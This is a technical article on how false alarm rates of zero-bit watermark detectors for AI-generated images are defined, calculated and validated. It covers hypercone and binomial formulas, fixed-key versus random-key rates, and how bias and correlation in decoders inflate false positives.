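# False alarm rates in zero-bit watermark detectors for generated images

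## What a zero-bit watermark detector decides, and what counts as a false alarm

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that software hides in an image so that other software can find it later. Companies that run image generators add watermarks to their images because metadata, the usual record of where a file came from, is lost when somebody takes a screenshot or a platform re-encodes the file. Google marks all of its AI-generated imagery, and *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than ten billion images and video frames.

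A zero-bit watermark carries no message, so its detector can report only whether the mark is present or absent. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the detector reports a mark in an image that never received one. Papers on watermarking usually give a false alarm rate for a detector, often one in a million or far lower. This rate often comes from a formula, because counting such rare events would require an enormous collection of images. How reliable the formula is depends on what the detector computes and on which images it is applied to.

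### From image to verdict

*Estimating the Probability of False Alarm for a Zero-Bit Watermarking Technique* (Furon, Jégourel and colleagues, 2009) breaks detection into three steps, which detectors for generated images also follow. The software first turns the image $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, a list of numbers. Current systems use a neural network for this, while older ones used wavelet coefficients. It then compares the feature vector with a secret key $u$ to produce a single number, the score $s(\phi(x),u)$. Finally, it checks the score against a threshold $\tau$ and flags the image if the score is high enough.

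Suppose a toy detector uses three features, an image yields $\phi(x)=(2,-1,2)$, and the key is $u=(1,-1,1)$. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The dot product is 5 and the lengths are 3 and $\sqrt{3}$, so the cosine is $5/(3\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags this image. Real feature vectors have dozens or hundreds of entries, but the calculation is the same.

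Some detectors count matching bits instead of taking a cosine. Others measure the distance between the feature vector and the key, and flag an image when that distance falls below the threshold. Negating the distance gives an equivalent score where high values indicate a watermark, and the formulas below use that convention.

Once the designer has chosen the extraction method and the score, the threshold is the only remaining setting that affects false alarms. Raising it makes false alarms rarer but also makes the detector miss more marked images, especially cropped or compressed ones. Furon and colleagues point out that the false alarm rate does not depend on how the mark is embedded, so one can study it before the embedding software exists. This requires only the detector and a supply of unmarked images.

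Gowal and colleagues define the false positive rate over all content that does not carry the watermark. This includes photographs, scanned drawings, and images from any generator that does not apply this particular watermark. If a detector for Google's watermark flags an unmarked image from another company's model, that is a false alarm, even though the image is synthetic. Gowal and colleagues stress the difference between establishing where an image came from and detecting that an AI made it.

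*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) first describes a false alarm loosely, as flagging a real image as AI-generated. Its formal definition covers flagging any image not watermarked with the secret key in question. The formal definition is better to work with. An image watermarked with a different key also counts as unmarked under this definition.

Because the class is so wide, a false alarm rate always applies to a particular population of images. A rate that holds for holiday photographs may not hold for logos, pixel art or nearly uniform images. Gowal and colleagues note that such images turn up regularly at internet scale but rarely in standard research datasets.

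### Detecting a mark and reading a message

Many current watermarks carry a message, such as a number that identifies a user or a model version. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) distinguish reading a message, which is a communication problem, from zero-bit watermarking, which is a detection problem. A message decoder typically outputs $M$ bits for any image, even an unmarked photograph, so the output of bits is not in itself evidence of a watermark.

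One can turn such a decoder into a zero-bit detector by fixing the expected bit string in advance and checking how closely the decoded bits match it. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) does this with 48 bits. For a target of one false alarm in a million, it flags an image when at least 41 bits match. Up to seven bits can therefore be wrong, so the detector tolerates some damage to the mark.

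*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) calls this an expected-payload test and contrasts it with a "blind" detector, which relies only on the decoder's own output. TrustMark, a widely available open watermark, has a blind detector whose error-correcting code either finds a valid codeword or reports failure. In an expected-payload test, the length of the string limits how low the false alarm rate can go. If the bits decoded from unmarked images behaved like fair coin flips, a 16-bit string would match perfectly in one of every 65,536 images on average, or about 15 in a million, so no threshold could bring the rate down to one in a million.

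Counting bits loses some information, because the software first rounds each of the $M$ real numbers produced by the network behind the decoder to 1 if it is positive and 0 if it is negative. Gesny and Giboulot skip the rounding. They turn the expected string into a vector by mapping each 0 to $-1$ and each 1 to $+1$, then divide by $\sqrt{M}$ to give it length one. The string 1011 becomes $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. That vector is the key, the raw network outputs are the feature vector, and the score is the cosine between them, as in the toy example. SynthID-Image instead has one output trained for detection alone, next to the outputs that carry the payload, so the presence of a mark does not have to be inferred from the message.

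### Three places to put the mark

Post-hoc watermarks are added to a finished image. A designer usually trains two neural networks together, one to add a barely visible pattern and one to find it after compression, cropping and similar edits. SynthID-Image, TrustMark and VideoSeal (a Meta watermark that also works on still images) are examples. The approach works with any generator because the marking software doesn't depend on how the image was made. It offers little protection once a generator's code is public. Fernandez and colleagues observe that a user can remove the watermark from the open-source Stable Diffusion by commenting out a single line.

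Fernandez and colleagues' own scheme, Stable Signature, builds the mark into the generator. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion compose an image in compressed form, then expand it to pixels with a separate network, the image decoder. They retrain this decoder for about a minute, until a fixed extractor outputs the chosen 48-bit string for every picture the decoder produces. Detection then works the same way as for a post-hoc mark.

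A seed-based watermark is a pattern placed in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. The model removes the noise step by step until an image is left, so the pattern shapes the whole picture. Tree-Ring, a scheme from 2023, writes rings into the Fourier transform of the starting noise. Its detector runs the diffusion model backwards to estimate that noise, a process called inversion, and then measures the distance between the estimate and the secret rings. Two related schemes are Gaussian Shading, which encodes a bit string in the noise using a stream cipher, and RoBIN, which inserts its pattern at an intermediate step of the generation.

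Inversion is slow (Gesny and colleagues needed 50 steps per image with Stable Diffusion 2), but a more awkward problem for false alarms is that a photograph never had any starting noise. Inversion still returns an array of numbers for it, and the score of an unmarked photograph depends on those numbers.

### The hypothesis test and the p-value

In statistical terms, the detector tests the null hypothesis $H_0$, that the image is unmarked, against the alternative $H_1$, that it carries the mark. A histogram of the detector's scores on many unmarked images approximates the *null distribution*. The false alarm rate is the share of that distribution at or above the threshold.

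Raw scores are hard to compare across detectors, since a cosine of 0.3 may be unremarkable with ten features and astonishing with a thousand. The p-value puts them on one scale. For an observed score $s_0$ it is

$$p = \Pr(S \ge s_0 \mid H_0),$$

the probability that an unmarked image would score at least that high. In the toy example, suppose that unmarked images send the three-number feature vector in every direction equally often. The cosine with any fixed key is then equally likely to fall anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, so the chance of reaching 0.96 is about $(1-0.96)/2$, or 2%. A detector that works with p-values flags an image when $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate that its operator is willing to accept.

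This rule delivers the rate it advertises because of a simple property. Suppose the score is continuous, so that exact ties have probability zero, and let $F$ be its cumulative distribution function under $H_0$. Then $p = 1 - F(S)$. The p-value is at most 0.01 exactly when the score lies in the top 1% of the null distribution, and an unmarked image lands there 1% of the time by definition. The same goes for every other level:

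$$\Pr(p \le \alpha \mid H_0) = \Pr\big(F(S) \ge 1-\alpha\big) = \alpha .$$

The p-values of unmarked images should be uniform between 0 and 1. Researchers can check this by running a detector on unmarked images and plotting a histogram of the p-values, which should be roughly flat. Too many p-values near zero mean that the detector will raise more false alarms than its operator intended.

Bit counts are discrete, so their p-values take only certain values instead of being spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 48 fair coin flips, the chance of at least 41 matches is about 0.31 in a million, and the chance of at least 40 is about 1.65 in a million. A detector with a target false alarm rate of one in a million must therefore require 41 matches, which makes it stricter than its target. This is harmless because validity requires only that p-values fall below a given level no more often than that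 level allows.

Fernandez and colleagues flag an image when the count is at least $\tau$, but their formula gives the probability that the count *exceeds* $\tau$. When $\tau$ is 41 of 48 bits, leaving out counts equal to $\tau$ lowers the computed false alarm rate from 0.31 to 0.05 in a million.

All of this assumes that the null distribution is known. If the designer uses the wrong one, the software will still output a number labeled as a p-value, but that number may be off by any amount. The 2% in the toy example came entirely from the assumption about directions.

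### Fixed key or random key

We have not yet specified what is random in "the probability of a false alarm". Gesny and colleagues note that the watermarking literature uses two definitions, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

One can hold the key fixed and draw the unmarked image $X$ at random. This gives the *fixed-key rate*:

$$P_{\text{fixed}}(u) = \Pr_X\big(s(\phi(X),u)\ge\tau\big).$$

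Or one can hold the image fixed and draw the key $U$ at random, which gives the *random-key rate*:

$$P_{\text{random}}(x) = \Pr_U\big(s(\phi(x),U)\ge\tau\big).$$

A platform that scans uploads with a single secret key needs the fixed-key rate, which is the share of innocent uploads that key will flag. Gesny and colleagues give copy protection as the classic case. They add that the rate is hard to compute because it requires a model of how $\phi(X)$ behaves across the vast variety of images.

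The random-key rate suits a dispute over one image. Suppose a studio gives each customer a different random key and later finds a leaked image that matches one of the keys. The studio would want to know how likely a newly drawn random key is to match that image by chance. This probability is much easier to calculate because the designer chose the distribution of the keys and knows it exactly.

*Optimal Watermark Embedding and Detection Strategies Under Limited Detection Resources* (2007) defines its error probabilities over a random image and an independent random watermark together, as a sum of products $P_X(x)P_U(u)$. The order of summation does not change the total, so the fixed-key rate averaged over all keys equals the random-key rate averaged over all images.

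A low random-key rate does not guarantee a low fixed-key rate, or vice versa. Suppose a scheme has a thousand possible keys, one of which flags every unmarked image while the other 999 flag none. The random-key rate for any unmarked image is one in a thousand, but an operator who draws the bad key has a fixed-key rate of 100%. Now suppose the detector flags one unmarked image in a thousand, say a plain grey square, under every key, and no others. Each key then has a fixed-key rate of one in a thousand, but the owner of the grey square faces a random-key rate of 100%.

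Experiments can also blur the two. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), a benchmark of how marks survive AI editing, tests two of its schemes with 100 keys on each of 600 images, which gives 60,000 scores per scheme. According to the paper, these are not 60,000 independent images. The pooled figure estimates the average over keys and images, so it could look acceptable even if one key produced too many false alarms.

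The random-key rate also holds only if the image is independent of the key. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states this condition in a theorem about text watermarking, which bounds false positives for any unwatermarked text that does not depend on the key. An attacker who queries a detector and adjusts a photograph until it sets off the alarm breaks this condition, so a false alarm rate does not measure this kind of forgery.

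### Why one in a hundred is not good enough

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on the harm they cause. GlobalSpec's *Digital Watermarking*, an overview of a textbook chapter on detection errors, uses the example of a company that monitors broadcasts to confirm that paid advertisements have aired. A missed watermark could damage relations with the advertiser, while a false alarm only makes the advertisement seem to have aired more often than it did.

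The harm from a false alarm depends on how the detector is used. Gesny and colleagues mention warning people on social networks that a picture is not real, and filtering synthetic images out of training data. A false alarm in the filter discards one real image, whereas a false warning on a news photograph could discredit a true report.

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a detector checks enough images. Among one billion unmarked images, a rate of 1 in 1,000 produces a million false alarms, and a rate of 1 in a million produces a thousand. Fernandez and colleagues make the same point about detectors that look for traces of AI generation without any watermark. The best one they knew of caught half of all generated images at a false positive rate of about 1 in 100. At that rate, a platform that receives a billion images a day would wrongly flag about ten million.

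Even these counts leave out the question that a moderator faces, which is whether a given flag is right. That depends on how common marked images are. Take a million images, 1% of which carry the mark, and a detector that finds 90% of marked images with a 1% false alarm rate. It correctly flags 9,000 of the 10,000 marked images. It also flags 1% of the 990,000 unmarked ones, which makes 9,900 false alarms. Of 18,900 flags, about 48% are right, so a moderator would do slightly better to bet against the detector each time it fires. In general, if a share $\pi$ of images carry the mark, the detector finds a share $d$ of those, and the false alarm rate is $f$, then the share of correct flags is

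$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $d$ held at 90%, the formula gives:

| False alarm rate | Flags that are right, if 1 image in 100 is marked | Flags that are right, if 1 image in 10,000 is marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99% |

The same arithmetic shows why a p-value is not the probability that an image is unmarked. A p-value of 0.01 is unusual for an unmarked image, but if marked images are rare, an image with that p-value may still be more likely to be unmarked than marked.

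A false alarm rate of one in a million has become a customary target. Gesny and Giboulot adopt it, following an earlier watermarking competition. They see little value in rates like $10^{-100}$ and prefer a modest guarantee that holds under every kind of attack. Even the modest target is hard to verify by counting false alarms. If the true rate is $P$ and one tests $n$ unmarked images, the relative error of the estimate is roughly $1/\sqrt{Pn}$. When $P$ is one in a million, a million images yield one false alarm on average, and the error is about as large as the rate itself. Reducing the error to 10% takes a hundred million images.

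Furon and colleagues thought this had damaged their field. When a watermark did badly in a robustness comparison, its designers could always reply that they had set their threshold for a lower false alarm rate than their competitors, and nobody could check rates below one in a million.

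## Theory: formulas that assume how unmarked images behave

A designer can calculate a false alarm rate without counting false alarms by assuming that the numbers a detector extracts from unmarked images follow a simple probability distribution. Two formulas cover most zero-bit detectors, one for those that compute a cosine and one for those that count matching bits. Both give the fixed-key rate and are exact when the extracted numbers follow the assumed distribution.

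### The share of directions close to the key

Let $X$ be the feature vector of a random unmarked image, with $M$ entries, and let the key $u$ be a unit vector. The score is the cosine $S = X\cdot u/\|X\|$, also called the normalized correlation. The formula assumes that $X$ is isotropic, which means that rotating it around the origin doesn't change its distribution. A vector of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and equal variances has this property, as do some non-Gaussian vectors.

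Under this assumption, the feature vector of an unmarked image is equally likely to point anywhere. A detector with threshold $c$ flags every vector within an angle $\theta=\arccos c$ of the key. In three dimensions those vectors fill a cone around the key, and in higher dimensions the region is called a hypercone. The cone cuts a round cap out of the unit sphere, and the false alarm rate is the share of the sphere's surface that the cap covers. The directions at an angle $\varphi$ from the key form a smaller sphere with radius $\sin\varphi$ and $M-2$ dimensions, so the share is

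$$\Pr(S\ge c)=\frac{\int_0^{\theta}\sin^{M-2}\varphi\,d\varphi}{\int_0^{\pi}\sin^{M-2}\varphi\,d\varphi}.$$

With three features this reduces to $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, which is where the 2% in the earlier toy example came from.

Miller and Bloom published a numerical method for this solid angle in 1999. Ten years later Furon and colleagues expressed surprise that nobody had noticed a simple closed form. To derive it, note that only the direction of $X$ matters, so we may take $X$ to be Gaussian and rotate the coordinates until the key is $(1,0,\dots,0)$. Then

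$$S^2=\frac{X_1^2}{X_1^2+X_2^2+\dots+X_M^2},$$

and a ratio of this kind follows a beta distribution with parameters $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{M-1}{2}$. Write $I_x(a,b)$ for the regularized incomplete beta function, which is the probability that a beta variable with parameters $a$ and $b$ is at most $x$. For a threshold $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(|S|\ge c)=1-I_{c^2}\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{M-1}{2}\right).$$

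This is the two-sided rate. It applies to a detector that ignores the sign of the cosine and therefore also flags vectors pointing directly away from the key. Large positive and large negative cosines are equally likely, so a detector that flags only positive ones has half that rate:

$$\Pr(S\ge c)=\tfrac12\left[1-I_{c^2}\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{M-1}{2}\right)\right].$$

For a negative cosine the minus sign becomes a plus, because more than half of all unmarked images score higher than a negative number.

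Gesny and colleagues print these signs the other way round, with the plus for positive cosines. The minus sign is correct there. When the cosine is 1, the beta function is also 1, so the minus sign gives a p-value of 0, whereas the plus sign gives a p-value of 1, which would make a perfect match to the key the weakest possible evidence of a watermark. The reversal is presumably a misprint, since the theoretical rates they plot agree with their measurements once they have corrected their detectors.

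The paper by Furon and colleagues contains a similar slip. It defines a one-sided score but gives the two-sided rate. For 20 features and a threshold of 0.95, it reports $4.7\times10^{-11}$, while the one-sided value is $2.4\times10^{-11}$. A factor of two hardly matters next to the errors discussed below, but it matters when comparing thresholds from different papers.

*Beyond Bit Matching* (2026), which proposes a watermark for telling apart copies given to different users, avoids the sign problem by writing the same distribution in a form that covers both positive and negative scores. If $X$ is isotropic, $(1+S)/2$ follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $(M-1)/2$.

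The cosine needed for a one-sided rate of one in a million falls quickly as the number of features grows:

| Number of features | Cosine needed | Angle from the key |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (Stable Signature) | 0.62 | 52° |
| 100 (TrustMark) | 0.45 | 63° |
| 256 (VideoSeal) | 0.29 | 73° |
| 1,024 | 0.15 | 81° |

In a high-dimensional space, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given key. The cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt M$ in magnitude, or 0.06 with 256 features, so a cosine of 0.29 is extremely unusual even though the vector is still 73 degrees from the key. For a two-sided detector with 256 features, the cosine threshold is 0.30.

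The exact expression is worth using because approximations can be far off. Furon and colleagues criticize the literature for relying on the central limit theorem, which approximates a sum of many terms by a Gaussian, because the approximation is least accurate in the tail. In their example, treating the cosine of 20 features as Gaussian with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{20}$ gives a rate of about $10^{-5}$ at the threshold of 0.95, which is several hundred thousand times too high. *Optimal Watermark Embedding and Detection Strategies Under Limited Detection Resources*, by Neri Merhav and Erez Sabbag, uses the simpler expression $\sin^M\theta$, which has the right exponential rate of decay as $M$ grows. At the 256-feature threshold it gives 12 in a million instead of one in a million. Both approximations overestimate the false alarm rate in these examples, so thresholds set with them would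 be stricter than necessary and miss more marked images.

*Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021) applies the two-sided version of the same formula to features from a neural network, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) repeats it. Both present the result as a random-key rate, for a key drawn uniformly at random. The value is identical because the angle between two vectors has the same distribution whichever of them points in a random direction.

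### Broken Arrows

Furon and Bas built *Broken Arrows* (2008) around the hypercone, as a practical version of Merhav and Sabbag's theory. It was the target in BOWS-2, an international contest to break a watermark. The software applies a wavelet transform, which describes the image as patterns at several scales. According to Bas and Furon's *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (2012), this produces 258,048 numbers for a 512×512 image. The software then projects these numbers onto a secret subspace of 256 dimensions, where the detection region consists of 30 double cones with perpendicular axes.

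To mark an image, the embedder finds the nearest cone and pushes the image's vector into it at right angles to the surface. If the vector reaches the axis, the embedder continues along the axis. The detector computes the absolute cosine between the image's vector and each of the 30 axes, then compares the largest value with a threshold. The designers put the false alarm probability below 3 in a million.

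The isotropy assumption is more plausible here than for a raw list of image features. Each of the 256 projected numbers combines a huge number of wavelet coefficients using pseudo-random weights, so there is no obvious reason for one direction in the small subspace to be more likely than another. This argument applies to typical secret projections, but an operator uses only one, which may not be typical. With 30 cones, the total false alarm rate can also be up to 30 times the rate for a single cone. Furon and colleagues could calculate the average rate over all secret keys, but for any particular key they found no method except simulation.

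Plain simulation would be impractical at these rates, so they devised a faster method. The program draws a few thousand random feature vectors, ranks them by score and keeps the top half. It copies the survivors and perturbs each copy slightly, in a way that preserves the assumed distribution, rejecting any change that takes the score below the current cutoff. It then ranks the vectors and keeps the top half again. Each round halves the probability that a random vector scores above the cutoff, so after 34 rounds that probability is about $6\times10^{-11}$. In a test where the true answer was $4.7\times10^{-11}$, all of a thousand runs gave estimates between $3.6$ and $6.0\times10^{-11}$, using about 430,000 detection trials each. Ordinary counting would have needed more than two trillion trials for similar precision.

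The method does not need a closed-form formula, but it still relies on an assumption about how unmarked images behave. The program draws its vectors from a statistical model, and Furon and colleagues warn that the estimate is accurate only if the model matches the features of real images.

### Counting matching bits

The second formula is for expected-payload tests. It assumes that an unmarked image yields $n$ independent fair bits. Each bit then matches the key with probability one half, whatever the key is. There are $\binom nj$ ways to match exactly $j$ bits, and each has probability $2^{-n}$, so the number of matches $K$ follows the binomial distribution:

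$$\Pr(K\ge\tau)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{j=\tau}^{n}\binom nj=I_{1/2}(\tau,\,n-\tau+1).$$

With 100 bits, the chance of at least 73 matches is 2.3 in a million and the chance of at least 74 is 0.83 in a million. A detector with a target false alarm rate of one in a million therefore needs at least 74 matches. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of invisible image watermarks, describes this calculation as the widely used way to estimate false alarm rates. Its formula, like that of Fernandez and colleagues, gives the chance of strictly more than $\tau$ matches, so the same detector has $\tau=73$.

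The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent terms, also gives a simple upper limit on the false alarm rate. For 74 matches, the limit is 6.1 in a million, which is about seven times too high. It is safe to use only if the bits are independent.

Isotropy is the stronger of the two assumptions. If the raw network outputs are isotropic, their signs are independent and fair, so the binomial formula also holds. The reverse is not true, because the bits record only the signs of the outputs, not their sizes. The theoretical false alarm rate can therefore be correct when a decoder counts bits but wrong when it computes a cosine.

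### Bias

Suppose that each of 100 decoded bits takes its more common value 60% of the time on unmarked images, independently of the others. If the key contains the more common value in every position, each bit matches with probability 0.6. The expected number of matches rises from 50 to 60, and a threshold of 74 matches is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.8. The false alarm rate at that threshold rises from 0.83 in a million to 2,400 in a million (0.24%), nearly 3,000 times higher.

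Other keys do much better with the same decoder. Where the key contains the less common value, the bit matches only 40% of the time, and the two kinds of position offset each other:

| Positions where the key agrees with the lean | False alarm rate at 74 matches |
|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.24% |
| 60 of 100 | 3.7 in a million |
| 50 of 100 | 0.5 in a million |
| 0 of 100 | 5 in a trillion |

The false alarm rate averaged over all possible keys is exactly 0.83 in a million, the same as for an unbiased decoder. Whatever 100 bits the decoder outputs, a key chosen by coin flips matches each of them with probability one half. Results pooled over many random keys will therefore agree with the binomial formula however biased the decoder is. Gesny and colleagues found that the pooled rate for trained decoders matched the formula, but a key aligned with the bias produced far more false alarms.

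A key chosen at random is unlikely to match the lean everywhere, but a partial match is enough to raise the false alarm rate. About one random key in 35 agrees with the lean in 60 or more positions, and for those keys the rate is nearly four times the target or higher. If an operator picks a default string for convenience instead, there is no guarantee that a close match is unlikely.

A cosine detector has the same weakness. With 256 independent Gaussian features of equal variance and a threshold of 0.29, its false alarm rate is one in a million if every feature has mean zero. The rate rises to about 7 in 10,000 if every mean is shifted by 0.1 standard deviations in the direction of the key, and to about 5% if the shift is 0.2. Shifts this small are hard to notice in a single feature, but the cosine adds them up across all 256. If the key points the opposite way, a one-sided detector almost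 never raises a false alarm, but a two-sided detector's false alarm rate still rises because it also flags strongly negative cosines.

### Correlation

Bits can be perfectly fair and still cause trouble if they tend to move together. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, let $e_i$ be the key's value in position $i$, and let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between decoded bits $i$ and $j$ on unmarked images. If all the bits are fair, the mean number of matches is $n/2$ and the variance is

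$$\operatorname{Var}(K)=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e_i e_j\,\rho_{ij}.$$

If the bits are independent, only the terms with $i=j$ remain, so for 100 bits the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5. A correlation of 0.05 between every pair of bits would be hard to see in any single pair. But if the key is all ones, each of the 9,900 off-diagonal terms then adds 0.05 to the sum. The variance rises to $\tfrac14(100+495)=148.75$ and the standard deviation to 12.2, which puts a count of 74 about two standard deviations above the mean.

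The false alarm rate also depends on how the correlation arises. In one standard model, the beta-binomial, each image has its own probability of matching each bit of the key, and this probability varies smoothly around one half. The resulting rate is 2.6%. Suppose instead that there are two equally common kinds of image, one matching each bit with probability 0.612 and the other with probability 0.388. The pairwise correlation is still 0.05 and the standard deviation is still 12.2, but the rate is 0.24%. A table of correlations can therefore show that the binomial formula is wrong, but it doesn't determine the correct rate.

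The effect of correlation also depends on the key. If the key has 50 ones and 50 zeros, most of the cross terms cancel, and the variance is 23.75, slightly below the 25 for independent bits. Averaged over random keys, the variance is exactly 25. An all-ones key is the worst choice when every pair of bits is positively correlated, but the worst key is different for other patterns of correlation.

For a cosine detector, the corresponding problem is that the features vary more in one direction than in others. If the standard deviation along the key is twice that in every perpendicular direction, a 256-feature detector set for a false alarm rate of one in a million has an actual rate of about 0.8%. Dividing by the length of the feature vector doesn't correct this, because that length comes mostly from the other 255 directions.

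### Scale and distance

One advantage of the cosine is that it does not depend on the length of the feature vector. Merhav and Sabbag's calculation starts from Gaussian features with unknown variance, but the step that gives the false alarm rate uses only radial symmetry. The cosine formula is still exact if some images produce vectors a hundred times longer than others, provided that the directions are uniform.

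To set a threshold on the raw correlation $X\cdot u$ for a given false alarm rate, the designer needs to know the scale of the correlation on unmarked images. Suppose the correlation is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a false alarm rate of one in a million, the threshold should be $4.75\sigma$. If the designer's estimate of $\sigma$ is 20% too low, the threshold is $3.8\sigma$ and the rate is 72 in a million. If the estimate is half the true value, the rate is 0.9%.

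A correct average scale is not enough either, because images differ. Suppose the scale is right for 99% of images, but the other 1% have features three times as large, perhaps because they have a lot of sharp texture. For those images the threshold is only 1.58 standard deviations away, and 5.7% of them exceed it. This is enough to raise the overall rate to about 570 in a million.

Distance detectors have a different problem with scale, which is easiest to see from the identity

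$$\|X-u\|^2=\|X\|^2+\|u\|^2-2\,X\cdot u.$$

The distance between an image's feature vector $X$ and the key $u$ can be small because the image resembles the key or because $X$ is short. If the features are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\|X-u\|^2/\sigma^2$ follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which Tree-Ring uses to compute its p-values. A fixed $\sigma^2$ can cause false alarms when $X$ is short. For example, with 100 features of variance one and a key whose squared length is 100, unmarked images have an average squared distance of 200 from the key, and a target false alarm rate of one in a million puts the threshold at about 102.5. An image whose features are all zero has a squared distance of 100, so the detector would flag it.

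An image whose features are all zero has a squared distance of exactly 100 from the key, so the detector flags it. It also flags the image with every other key of that length, as with the grey square earlier. When features are a fifth of the expected size, the distance falls below the threshold for about a third of images. Short vectors, by contrast, have no larger cosines on average than long ones, but a vector of exact zeros has no cosine, so the software needs a separate rule for it.

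Rescaling each image's features before measuring the distance removes this failure. It also changes the calculation, because the detector estimates the scale from the same image it is testing.

### Heavy tails

Features from real images often have heavy tails, meaning very large values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Wavelet coefficients, for example, have heavy tails because they are near zero in smooth areas and large at edges. The effect on false alarms depends strongly on whether the features become large separately or together.

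If features take large values independently of one another, a key that spreads its weight evenly over many of them averages out most of the excess false alarms. For example, the Laplace distribution has much heavier tails than a Gaussian. With 256 independent Laplace features, a detector that applies the Gaussian threshold for a one-in-a-million false alarm rate to the raw correlation has an actual rate of about 1.2 in a million. If the features become large together, as in the sharply textured images above, the rate can be hundreds of times higher than intended. Using the cosine removes this shared factor, but its false alarm formula still assumes that the feature vectors of unmarked images have uniformly distributed directions.

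Whitening, a common repair for bias and correlation, subtracts the mean of the feature vectors and removes the correlations between their components. It does not guarantee isotropy, which requires the vectors' directions to be uniformly distributed. For example, a detector might have 256 features, with each unmarked image producing exactly one nonzero feature, chosen at random and equally likely to be positive or negative. The features already have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, so whitening changes only their scale. Yet a key that points along one of the axes has a cosine of 1 with one unmarked image in 512.

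A key that spreads its weight evenly causes no false alarms in this example, since its cosine with any image is only 1/16. But the example can be rotated so that the 256 possible directions are strings of $+1$ and $-1$, divided by 16. The covariance is still the same in every direction, but some evenly spread keys now have a false alarm rate of one in 512.

Real decoders are unlikely to behave so strangely. A more practical worry is that a small group of similar images, such as plain backgrounds or screenshots of the same page, may have feature vectors that cluster in one direction. Such a group might barely affect the mean or covariance of a large dataset but still cause most of the false alarms for a key near that direction.

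### Checking the assumptions

Researchers compare these formulas with unmarked images, but the comparison has to cover the relevant keys and the relevant part of the distribution. *WARP* decodes 100,000 unmarked photographs with 100-bit TrustMark. A chi-square test shows that the bits are not perfectly independent and fair. For false alarm rates up to 1%, however, a threshold from the binomial formula detects nearly the same share of marked images as one from the photographs.

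This is reassuring for a benchmark of detection rates, but weak evidence about false alarms. If marked images usually match more than 90 bits, moving the threshold from 74 to 80 would hardly change how many of them the detector finds. The benchmark also gives its 5,000 marked images random messages, and averaging over those messages hides bias and correlation for the reasons above. The paper also acknowledges that its reference set is too small to test a rate of one in a million.

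A formula's agreement with measured false alarm rates at 1% is little evidence that it holds at much lower rates. Suppose that the binomial formula holds for nearly all images, but one image in 100,000 always matches the key. At a nominal rate of 1%, the true rate is 1.001%, too small a difference to detect in an experiment of ordinary size, but at a nominal rate of one in a million, the true rate is about 11 in a million. A sample of 100,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none of the images that always match.

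In their benchmark of open watermarks, Kazempourradi and colleagues call the evidence for a detector "analytic" if the binomial formula gives at most one false match in a million and no unmarked file in their tests reaches the threshold. Their target is looser, at one false alarm in a thousand, but to establish it by observation alone they would have needed 3,688 independent unmarked sources without a single false alarm, far more than they had. They therefore rely on the formula, and they say that the match counts they observed are consistent with its assumption but cannot prove it.

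The stated assumption is that the decoded bits are independent of the expected payload. This is enough when the payload is drawn uniformly at random, but not when it is fixed in advance, because a fixed payload is independent of any decoder's output, even if the decoder always returns the same string. With a fixed payload, the formula requires each decoded bit to be equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the bits to be independent of one another.

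*Beyond Bit Matching* uses the cosine formula only after testing it. The system first removes the bias estimated from a set of unmarked images by subtracting their average feature vector. The paper then pairs held-out unmarked images with random registered keys and compares their cosines with the predicted curve. The curve fits the paper's own detector, so the paper uses the analytic threshold of 0.148 for 1,024 dimensions. Random pairing makes this a weak test, because uniformly random keys would reproduce the curve for any decoder, but the formula still failed it for one competing method, SS-FM, which had a large nonzero mean. For SS-FM, the paper fits a parametric distribution to the held-out scores and takes the threshold from the fit. Most of the scores that determine such a fit lie near the middle of the distribution, so a threshold for a one-in-a-million false alarm rate still depends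 on the assumed shape of the tail.

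## Theory: guarantees that come from the randomness of the secret key

The formulas for isotropic features and fair bits depend on the distribution of unmarked images. The random-key rate depends instead on the distribution of the key, which the designer chose. For some detectors, this rate has an exact formula that holds for every image, including logos, blank pages and the output of future generators.

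### A proof that needs no model of images

In an expected-payload test with $n$ bits, let $b_1,\dots,b_n$ be the bits that the decoder extracts from an unmarked image. Let the key $K$ consist of $n$ fair coin flips, independent of each other and of the image. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if $K_i=b_i$ and 0 otherwise.

Since the image is fixed, $b_i$ is a constant. The coin flip $K_i$ equals it with probability one half, whether the constant is 0 or 1. Each $Z_i$ depends on a different coin flip, so the $Z_i$ are independent. The number of matches is therefore a sum of $n$ independent fair coin flips:

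$$\Pr_K\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i\ge\tau\Big)=\frac1{2^n}\sum_{j=\tau}^n\binom nj .$$

This is the binomial formula again, but without any condition on the decoder, whose bits can be biased or correlated.

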